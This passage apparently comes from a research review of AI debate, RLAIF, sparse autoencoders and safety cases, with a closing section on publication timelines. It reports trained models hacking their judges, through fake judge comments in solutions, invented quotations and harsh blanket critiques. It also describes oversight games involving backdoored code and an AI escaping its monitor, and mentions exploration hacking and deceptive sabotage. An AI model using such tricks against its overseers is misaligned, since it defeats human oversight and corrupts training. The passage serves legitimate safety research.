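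The second half of their condition looks weaker after the June results. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judge mostly agrees with the critic without properly checking its claims. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they come only from cases where the judge's verdict was correct. The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors.

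Discussion after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the three pairings that improved, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. For a single verdict, one independent critique therefore gives nearly all the benefit without the extra rounds. Rebuttals could still matter in training, where a critic that benefits from bluffing has time to learn to do it.

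### Rewarding a model with a judge's verdicts

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a model supplies the judgments. Its main problem is reward hacking. The judge stays fixed during training, so over thousands of attempts the model being trained can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly rates highly.

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The trained model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The baseline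 had no Bob, so the judge saw only Alice's solution.

The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a third version, which rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. That version gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's rewards could achieve.

Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising even after Alice's accuracy peaked and fell. Alice learned to write comments in her solutions as if they came from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

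To track how well the judge could still tell right from wrong, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TN is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, and the other letters have the same meaning as before. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Here is an invented example with 70 correct and 30 wrong answers:

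| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| After reward hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Alice's answers are no better in the second row, but her reward is much higher. Someone who saw only the reward would think training was going well. The coefficient also falls if the judge starts rejecting correct answers, so it can detect a critic who exploits the judge.

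With Bob, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers. The paper's headline figure is the share of the gap between the last two that debate closed:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less precise than it looks, because it is one small difference divided by another. The 77.3% figure comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics treat several attempts at the same question as independent, which overstates the certainty that debate has the higher peak.

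The lasting accuracy of the judge matters more than the two-point gain. The researchers found each run's peak by comparing Alice's answers with the correct ones. Developers who need a judge don't have the correct answers, and the reward keeps rising after the baseline peaks, so they couldn't tell when to stop. They would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model. With debate, training too long does little harm, at least over the length of these runs. Comparing the peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice.

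Rewards from the judge carried over to new questions better than rewards for correct answers did, which helps explain why hacking is so hard to avoid. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling the judge may work on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

### Keeping the critic under control

The main result depends on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The team limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, but did not limit his private reasoning. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

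Even with the limit, Bob did not become an honest critic. Some of his objections identified real gaps in Alice's solutions, but others quibbled about the problem's wording. With 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward for attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty is mostly unimportant, because after training developers would keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a lawyer who must argue his side whatever the facts. This is reasonable as long as his attacks make correct answers more rewarding for Alice than wrong ones. Some errors are also too subtle to explain within the 150-word limit.

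Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob now bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy nearly to the level that debate without a rebuttal had reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference in preliminary runs, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. Rebuttals may therefore be useful mainly when a trained critic can easily fool the judge.

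Another of their experiments separates the two parts of the condition proposed by Elasky and colleagues. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to classify the solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore be better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and still have trouble convincing the judge.

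### Why the 2026 studies seem to disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose there too, but the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a four-turn version, the critic first said the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

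Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment approached the question without changing any model's weights. For each problem they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if each player submitted the most successful of n random attempts. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it is the one submitted is

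(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 equally likely solutions and ten attempts, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being chosen (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2% for a random choice. This selection imitates the pressure of training, and the researchers can apply it to one player at a time, but it can't produce tricks the model wouldn't already try.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by how much they appealed to the judge lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also choosing the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain, but the experiment covered only 28 problems, and the margins of error do not rule out a small benefit. On formal proofs, adding a rebuttal made the solutions less accurate, and letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

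The table shows the main differences between the three studies:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition maths | An easier maths benchmark | Code, grid puzzles and formal proofs |
| Solver at the start | Slightly below the judge, with room to improve | Close to the top score before the researchers restricted its reasoning | Below 60% on the chosen problems |
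| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, answering with a single token |
| How players improve | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from many attempts |
| Length of critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | No training of the critic's length |
| Solver's accuracy with a critic | Rises, then holds | Rises | Usually higher than without a critic |
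| Judge | Stays reliable for longer | Rejects more correct solutions | Less overfitting to its errors |

The length of the critiques most likely explains why the judge held up in one study and not in the other. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of Bob's critiques, he exploited the judge as well. The two teams therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Both saw critics exploit the judge, and one found that limiting the length of critiques mostly prevented it.

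Wells and colleagues blamed the exploitation on two rules of their game: the critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, and the critic speaks last. Those rules can't be the whole explanation, because they also apply to Kenton and colleagues' main version of debate. The rules may make exploitation likely but not inevitable.

The judge's strength probably matters too. When Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, the same behaviour developed more slowly. Kenton and colleagues found that their weakened judge became unreliable sooner than the normal one.

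It is harder to explain why accuracy kept rising in Wells and colleagues' study while the judge deteriorated. A judge that rejects most solutions can still provide a useful reward if it accepts correct solutions slightly more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, for example, the solver still gains by being right. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, Bob won so consistently that the outcomes may have varied too little to learn from.

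Another possible explanation is the solver's starting ability. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems when given enough tokens to reason, but they limited it to 768. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to reach familiar solutions in fewer tokens, which is easier than learning new mathematics and can work with a less reliable judge. They also trained for only about 100 steps, so accuracy might have fallen with longer training.

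The studies also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an unimproved critic did about as well as an improved one. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. Selecting from a fixed set of attempts may put too little pressure on the solver for the difference to show. In long training, Alice can learn what a fixed critic misses, while a critic that is also learning can adapt.

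No team has yet varied these factors one at a time. Wells and colleagues estimated that a training run costs about $250, so repeating their experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques would be cheap. Other researchers would find the DeepMind experiment harder to repeat exactly, because its mathematics problems and training algorithm are proprietary.

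## Why claims about scaling resist quick tests

Researchers can't test directly whether debate works on AI systems far more capable than their judges, because those systems don't exist yet. They can only run debates with current models and argue about what the results imply for later ones. They face the same problem with the open question about RLHF.

A failed test today may only mean that the models are too weak. Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between GPT-4 debaters did not. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the three pairings that benefited from debate were also the most capable. Debate may also stop working after it succeeds in a test, because a more capable debater may find tricks that current models miss.

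### Two curves through the same points

Suppose that g is the capability gap between the debaters and the judge, measured in points on some rating scale. Here are two invented theories of how often the judge is right after a debate, in percent:

steady decline: 85 − 0.02g

collapse: 85 − 0.02g − 20 / (1 + e^(−(g − 500)/50))

In the collapse theory, once the gap reaches about 500 points, debaters learn to make arguments that the judge can't assess, and the judge does no better than guessing.

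| Capability gap | Steady decline | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 83% | 83% |
| 200 | 81% | 81% |
| 300 | 79% | 79% |
| 400 | 77% | 75% |
| 600 | 73% | 55% |
| 800 | 69% | 49% |

If present models allow gaps of up to 300 points, every experiment fits both theories almost equally well. At 300, the theories' predictions differ by about a third of a percentage point, and researchers would need roughly 50,000 judgments to get a margin of error that small. At a gap of 600, about 25 judgments would be enough to tell the theories apart. A hundred more teams working at a gap of 300 would therefore learn less about this question than one team with a much better model.

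The real curve could also bend upwards. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Debate should improve with scale if the critics' skill grows faster than the difficulty of criticising the answers, and get worse if it grows more slowly. Nobody can tell which will happen just from knowing that both trends exist.

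### Imitating the future with non-experts

The usual way around the problem is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into an experimental method in 2022. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help, and the researchers compare their results with the experts'. For example, laypeople might answer medical questions with help from a model that answers such questions better than they do, and doctors would then mark the answers. If the laypeople do as well as the doctors, they have obtained reliable answers from a system they could not check by themselves.

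The debates about hidden stories follow the same pattern, and the experts are people who have read the story. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge for their 2026 training experiment for a similar reason, but the gap was modest. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, and the model it supervised reached 74.7% at its best.

Sandwiching imitates the supervisors' ignorance fairly well but is less realistic in other ways. Researchers can use the experts' answers to see when a method has failed, then change the rules and try again. Supervisors of a system that outperforms every expert would have no such answers. Also, some person knows and could explain whatever the model in a sandwiching experiment knows, while a more capable system might rely on reasoning that nobody could follow even with a good explanation.

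Success with one kind of non-expert judge also doesn't establish success with another, as Carro and colleagues' mixed results with model judges show. They concede that the general benchmarks they used are a limited measure of the capability gap. A debater may be far ahead of its judge at mathematics and only slightly ahead at persuasion, and it is unclear which of these gaps an experiment should reproduce.

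### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

Instead of testing one gap, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured many and fitted a trend. Engels and his co-author Kantamneni also led the SAE probing study. They had 14 language models play four games, in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five Guards try to work out which player is the Houdini before it has eliminated too many of them.
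- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its normal tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. The Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and another model narrates what happens.

The researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

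chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability by the models' Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, which reflect people's preferences between chatbots, and then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability.

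Judges in Debate improved with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. This is encouraging for debate, although on one of the four question sets neither role improved much. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved much faster than the Guards. The more capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, but their backdoors were no harder to detect. That source of improvement must run out once nearly all their backdoors work, so a line fitted to the early part of this trend would exaggerate the later danger.

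Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. This works only if every step succeeds. Suppose that ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and that Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability. A single step across a 400-point gap in general ability succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 56% because the extra step adds another chance to fail.

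With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. All decline further as the gap grows. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, as Engels and colleagues point out, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's rate of 51.7% therefore means that the judge contributes almost nothing at this gap.

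These estimates extrapolate from models with general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The calculation extends the fitted lines without limit, although the researchers' theory includes plateaus where a model is too weak to play at all or already plays perfectly. It also assumes that the steps are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make later mistakes more likely. And the Houdinis deceived because a prompt told them to, so the results may be a poor guide to a model that training has made deceptive.

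### An error that nobody can find

Debate could work with present models and later fail because of the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater knows that an argument contains an error but can't locate it. This problem didn't arise in the earlier example about counting primes, because Bob could always find Alice's false claim.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633, which equals 89 × 97, is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root, so Alice argues that nothing from 2 to 92 divides 8,633. She splits this into four claims: that there is no factor in 2–24, in 25–47, in 48–70, or in 71–92. The last claim is false because of 89. Bob can tell that Alice is wrong with a fast test that doesn't require knowing any factor. If 8,633 were prime, dividing 2^8632 by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is not 1.

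Bob can try all 91 possible factors of such a small number. If the number were several hundred digits long, he could still run the fast test, but no known method would find the factor in a reasonable time, so he would have to guess which of Alice's claims to challenge. If she splits the disputed range into ten parts in each of six rounds, he has a one in a million chance of ending up at the false claim. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, but she can keep up the lie with very little effort because splitting ranges takes no skill.

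The judge has no good rule for cases where Alice's argument is too long to check and Bob fails to find an error. If Alice wins these cases, she can win with false arguments, but if she loses them, honest debaters will also lose whenever the truth takes a long argument.

Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had come up in debates between people. Most later experiments could hardly have revealed it. They mainly used questions about short stories and broke arguments down very little, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The paper still lists whether such arguments will emerge in practice as an open question.

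### What the theorems prove

The 2018 theorem about debate assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power, who could find the factor, so it doesn't rule out obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced this assumption. In outline, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only modestly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is, so for a legal contract of any length, a person would read a few sentences.

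The debaters must be able to produce reasoning that a person could in principle check in full. This requirement prevents the trick with the large number, since Alice would have to write out every division. It also removes much of the original appeal of debate, that debaters could go straight to the disputed point without writing everything down.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to recover that advantage. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to give each one a probability, not find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that claim, and a human judges the last one. If Alice got the direction right, her reward depends on how far off Bob was.

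If Alice splits the large number's possible factors into ten ranges, Bob can give each a 10% chance of containing the factor and still be certain that one of them does. Alice can't tell which range it is, so whichever she picks, she will usually gain only a small reward for Bob's 10% error. If she splits that range into ten again, his error is about 1%, so obfuscation is no longer a good strategy for her.

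An honest Alice now has a harder job, because Bob can express a little doubt about every one of her claims. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any single supporting claim is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of the 40 would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared. If any ten are equally likely to be the bad ones, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000, and a one in a thousand chance of error at each step could be enough to guarantee that the proof fails.

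If Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every smaller question it raises, she can earn a positive reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low, even when her argument is unstable, and he doesn't need much more computation than she uses. However, some true answers lose because nobody can find a stable argument for them.

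"Not much more computation" refers to a bound on Bob's computation that includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The protocol improves most on ordinary debate when ρ is much smaller than q, so a larger q helps, but it also quickly raises the bound. Because the bound is an upper limit, a real Bob might need far less computation.

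### Why a theorem does not replace an experiment

The proof about CCS only had to refute a guarantee, but a proof that debate works is useful only if all its assumptions are true of real debaters and judges, which takes experiments to check.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but we have to assume that training would find it. The proof constructs the strategy with a procedure that, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues write, "cannot be run", because each step needs the true answers. The proof also treats human judgment as the standard of truth, but systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, according to a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and others that Carro and colleagues cite. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

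According to the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint also had an error in the main theorem, caused by how the preprint defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it. Even the basic structure of the protocols is still changing. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with similar aims that need only one debater.

### What a safety case for debate still lacks

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, three of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute with Irving, sketched one for an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.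 They train the system through debate, both before and during its use.

Even for this restricted setting, developers would still have to show that:

- Training has reached nearly the best possible play. A model might avoid trying certain good arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They don't know how to rule this out.
- The best play is to give correct answers. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, stable arguments for the relevant questions, and judges without serious systematic errors.
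- Truths in the field can be defended by argument at all. A good researcher's sense of which project is promising may come from long experience and be hard to justify step by step.
- Debaters can't win by changing the meaning of a word between one part of an argument and another. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, because the judge sees only the last claim.
- The error rate stays low during use, which depends on retraining the system often enough.
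- The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The last condition leads to a simple calculation. If the system takes 20,000 actions in a run and 0.1% are bad, developers should expect about 20 bad actions. That may be acceptable if sabotaging a research project takes 200 bad actions, but not if it takes five. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, since a deceptive system would save its errors for when they matter most. The calculation also requires each run to be isolated, because otherwise the system could spread its sabotage over many runs.

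They conclude that the argument is not strong with the techniques of 2025. The training results of 2026 suggest that debate can keep a judge's rewards accurate for longer, but they don't address exploration hacking or judges' systematic errors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally to alignment safety cases. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, while the AI versions are mostly attempts to justify a finished system.

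### Larger sparse autoencoders

One scaling claim about SAEs, that they could be trained on large language models, was easy to confirm because those models already existed. Early SAEs worked on very small models, so scepticism was reasonable. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Both teams found latents with clear meanings, which showed that the method could run at this scale.

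The claim that a larger SAE captures all of a model's concepts is separate, and both studies found gaps in what their SAEs captured. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

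More latents reduce such gaps, and researchers could plot reconstruction error against SAE size and extrapolate. But Korznikov and colleagues found, using artificial data, that an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the features. A better language model would not supply the missing list of true concepts, so waiting for the next generation of models helps less than it does with debate.

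### What researchers can test early

Some parts of a scaling claim, such as the biases of human judges, don't depend on future models. The people who supervise later systems will have much the same biases as people today, so if wordy arguments sway judges now, they will probably still sway them in ten years. Experiments on these biases are among the best early evidence about debate, although they can't show how skilfully a future debater would exploit them.

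Researchers can also test whether a method's necessary conditions hold. For debate, Elasky and colleagues recommend checking before deployment that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. This requires only a set of questions with known answers. Failing the check is a reason not to use debate with that pair of models, but a later pair of better models may pass. A failure counts against debate in general only if greater capability can't fix it, which was true of the flaw in the CCS loss.

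Stability and obfuscation are testable in the same way. To test stability, a team could take real arguments from research papers, reverse a few of the supporting claims at a time, and record how often the conclusion changes. To test obfuscation, it could have debaters defend false claims about large numbers, where the error is known to be hard to find. If judges regularly accept such arguments from present models, researchers will know the protocol has a problem without waiting for better models.

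Trends over model generations provide weaker evidence, but they extend the range of measured gaps. The judge, the questions and the rules should stay the same while the debaters change, because otherwise an improvement might come from a more knowledgeable judge. Engels and colleagues compared 14 models over about two months, and repeating their games with later models would show whether the new results follow the same trends.

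Such a test is most convincing if the researchers publish their predictions before the next model comes out. In the invented example, the two theories' predictions differ by about two percentage points at a gap of 400, a difference that researchers could detect with around 1,200 judgments. The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted already give such predictions, since they imply a success rate for any two models with known general ratings. Researchers should also fix the rules of the debate when they register a prediction. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues put on critiques was a sensible repair, but a team that can change the rules after seeing the results could rescue almost any prediction.

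## Publication dates and simultaneous discoveries

Some claims about debate can't be tested until models improve, but researchers could test the main claims about CCS and SAEs as soon as they had the methods. Publication dates show how long those tests took to appear. They also show that separate teams often did similar work at almost the same time, which affects how much each extra paper adds to the evidence.

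### The three timelines compared

The table gives the date each of the four events became public, followed by the time since the method's first public version. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on a judgment about what counts.

| | CCS | SAEs | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Consistency identifies a model's knowledge | SAEs beat simpler methods on downstream tasks | A weaker judge can supervise stronger systems |
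| First public version | December 2022 | September 2023* | May 2018 |
| First objection | December 2022 (under 1 month) | Spring 2024 (about 7 months)* | November 2018 (6 months)* |
| First controlled test | March 2023 (3 months) | September 2024 (12 months)* | Spring 2022 (about 48 months)* |
| Independent agreement | June to August 2023 (7 to 8 months) that CCS is unreliable, December 2023 (12 months) that the explanation fails* | January 2025 (16 months)* | None by October 2026 (about 100 months)* |
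| Change of practice | Partial, no clear date* | March 2025 (18 months), partial* | No clear date* |

Formal publication dates can reverse the order of events. Two papers launched sparse autoencoders for language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. The formal version of the September paper, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), came out at a conference the next year, so its formal date places it after Anthropic's paper.

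The starting date for SAEs could also be December 2022, when the company Conjecture posted an interim report on the method, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Independent agreement would then have taken 25 months instead of 16.

The date of the first objection to SAEs is the least certain. In spring 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues warned in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can do well on the usual metrics and still not help with interpretability. They cited earlier work for this point, so they were probably not the first to raise it. The first controlled test in the table is a study by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found SAE latents worse than a model's ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography. Cunningham and colleagues had already compared SAEs with other methods in their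 own paper, but they tested how well each method located the features a model uses, which is not a downstream task.

The debate entries depend even more on definitions. Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper included an experiment with an image classifier as judge, so the time to the first test could be zero. The table instead uses the first comparison with human judges. Separate teams agreed in 2024 on the narrower claim that debate helps a model judge that cannot see the text, but this is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

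CCS and SAEs differ most in the time before the first controlled test was published, which was 3 months for CCS and 12 for SAEs. Independent agreement then took roughly 4 more months for both.

### What SAE researchers did first

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, one from Chaudhary and Geiger and the other from an unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues. They also cited three promising applications, each limited to a single example, and two favourable studies of probing. Their introduction cites 14 other papers from 2024 on better reconstruction, faster training, flaws in SAEs, the structure of models' representations, large public collections of SAEs, and benchmarks. Although an introduction doesn't cover the whole field, the imbalance is large.

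Work on new designs was especially concentrated. Kantamneni and colleagues date six designs to between 26 April and 31 July 2024: an update of the original ReLU design, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and p-annealing.

At least some of these designs fixed a real fault. Training can't directly minimise the number of active latents, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next. The early SAEs therefore minimised the sum of the latents' strengths instead:

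‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Suppose a single latent should have a strength of 5 and its direction has length 1. If the SAE gives it a strength of z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, training produces a strength of 4.5 instead of 5. The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of latents even when it has found the right ones, a fault known as shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed this by splitting the encoder into two parts, one that selects the active latents and another that estimates how strong they are. The penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer shrinks the estimates of strength. Their Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality.

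The study gave clear evidence of better reconstruction, but it was harder to tell whether the latents were more useful. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that there was "no consensus" on how to measure usefulness for downstream tasks, so they and their coworkers judged whether latents were interpretable, mostly without knowing which design each latent came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), so this was only weak evidence that they were easier to understand.

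Around the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Its priorities then changed considerably. Seven of the eight people who reported the negative result on harmful requests in March 2025 had also written the Gated paper less than a year before. Smith and colleagues write that they had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether the method could already do something useful.

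Researchers had good reason to work on SAE designs first. If SAEs had failed a test in 2023, the cause might have been shrinkage or the small size of the early SAEs, and supporters could reasonably have asked for another test with better SAEs. Public SAEs for a fairly capable model also became available only with Gemma Scope in August 2024, and the main baseline tests followed within six months.

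In hindsight, waiting for better designs did little to improve probing results. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, the newer ones had no statistically significant advantage over the older ones. A probing test of the original design in 2023 would probably have led to a similar conclusion, although their comparison used a 2024 model and can't show exactly what the earlier test would have found. Researchers could have run downstream tests alongside the design work to see which improvements helped with more than reconstruction scores.

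### Papers that arrive together

Sociologists call a discovery a "multiple" if several people make it independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples, including the development of calculus by Newton and Leibniz. They argued that an invention becomes likely once the knowledge it needs is in place, whoever makes it. Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He considered multiples the normal case and thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have been multiples if other researchers had not stopped working on them when they saw the result in print.

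The two SAE papers of autumn 2023 came from teams with earlier ties, although the papers look like independent simultaneous discoveries. Anthropic's work on how networks store more concepts than they have activations had prompted Conjecture's interim report in 2022. Conjecture's researchers thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's SAE paper, for comments on the report. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the interim report, also co-wrote the September 2023 paper with Robert Huben, who had posted one of the earliest objections to CCS.

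The interim report had shown that a simple SAE could recover known features from simulated activations, but the method struggled on real models. Bricken and Adam Shai each repeated the experiment on simulated data. A third replication, *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, was published with its code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Both teams therefore knew the basic idea by autumn 2023 and had a common starting point, but they got the method to work on language models separately. In *Comparing Anthropic's dictionary learning to ours*, a member of the September team acknowledged many similarities between the two papers. The two papers are still better evidence than one that the method could find interpretable latents, because the teams trained their SAEs on different models.

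The designs of 2024 were closely related too. JumpReLU was a successor to Gated from the same team. Rajamanoharan led the work on both, and the Gated paper already notes that its encoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU function. Neel Nanda co-authored the Gated and BatchTopK papers. TopK, which came from OpenAI about five weeks after Gated, is more likely to have been discovered independently. It avoids shrinkage differently, by fixing the number of active latents so that training needs no penalty on their strength. Five weeks is also very little time to design, train and write up SAEs for GPT-4, so the OpenAI team had probably started before the Gated paper came out.

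Several papers critical of SAEs then appeared in early 2025. In January, Wu and colleagues published their steering comparison, and Heap and colleagues reported that common SAE metrics give similar results for random and trained networks. Kantamneni and colleagues followed in February and Smith and colleagues in March. The February and March studies shared two researchers, and Smith and colleagues already knew of the other downstream results.

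Wu and colleagues provide the strongest independent evidence in this group. Kantamneni and colleagues did not include the steering result among the negative findings they knew of, which suggests they reached their conclusion without it. A conference deadline may explain some of the timing, since deadlines can make projects that started months apart appear together. The International Conference on Machine Learning, where Kantamneni and colleagues presented their paper, had a submission deadline at the end of January.

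The two main debate-training studies of 2026 seem to have been more independent. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) published *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* in the summer, and Kenton and colleagues, who published in August, described it as concurrent work. The teams had no authors in common, and Wells and colleagues do not mention the DeepMind project. Both teams used mathematics problems and a weaker model as the judge, and both included a version without a critic and a version rewarded for correct answers. They could easily have chosen this design separately, because mathematics has answers that researchers can check and the other versions are natural comparisons.

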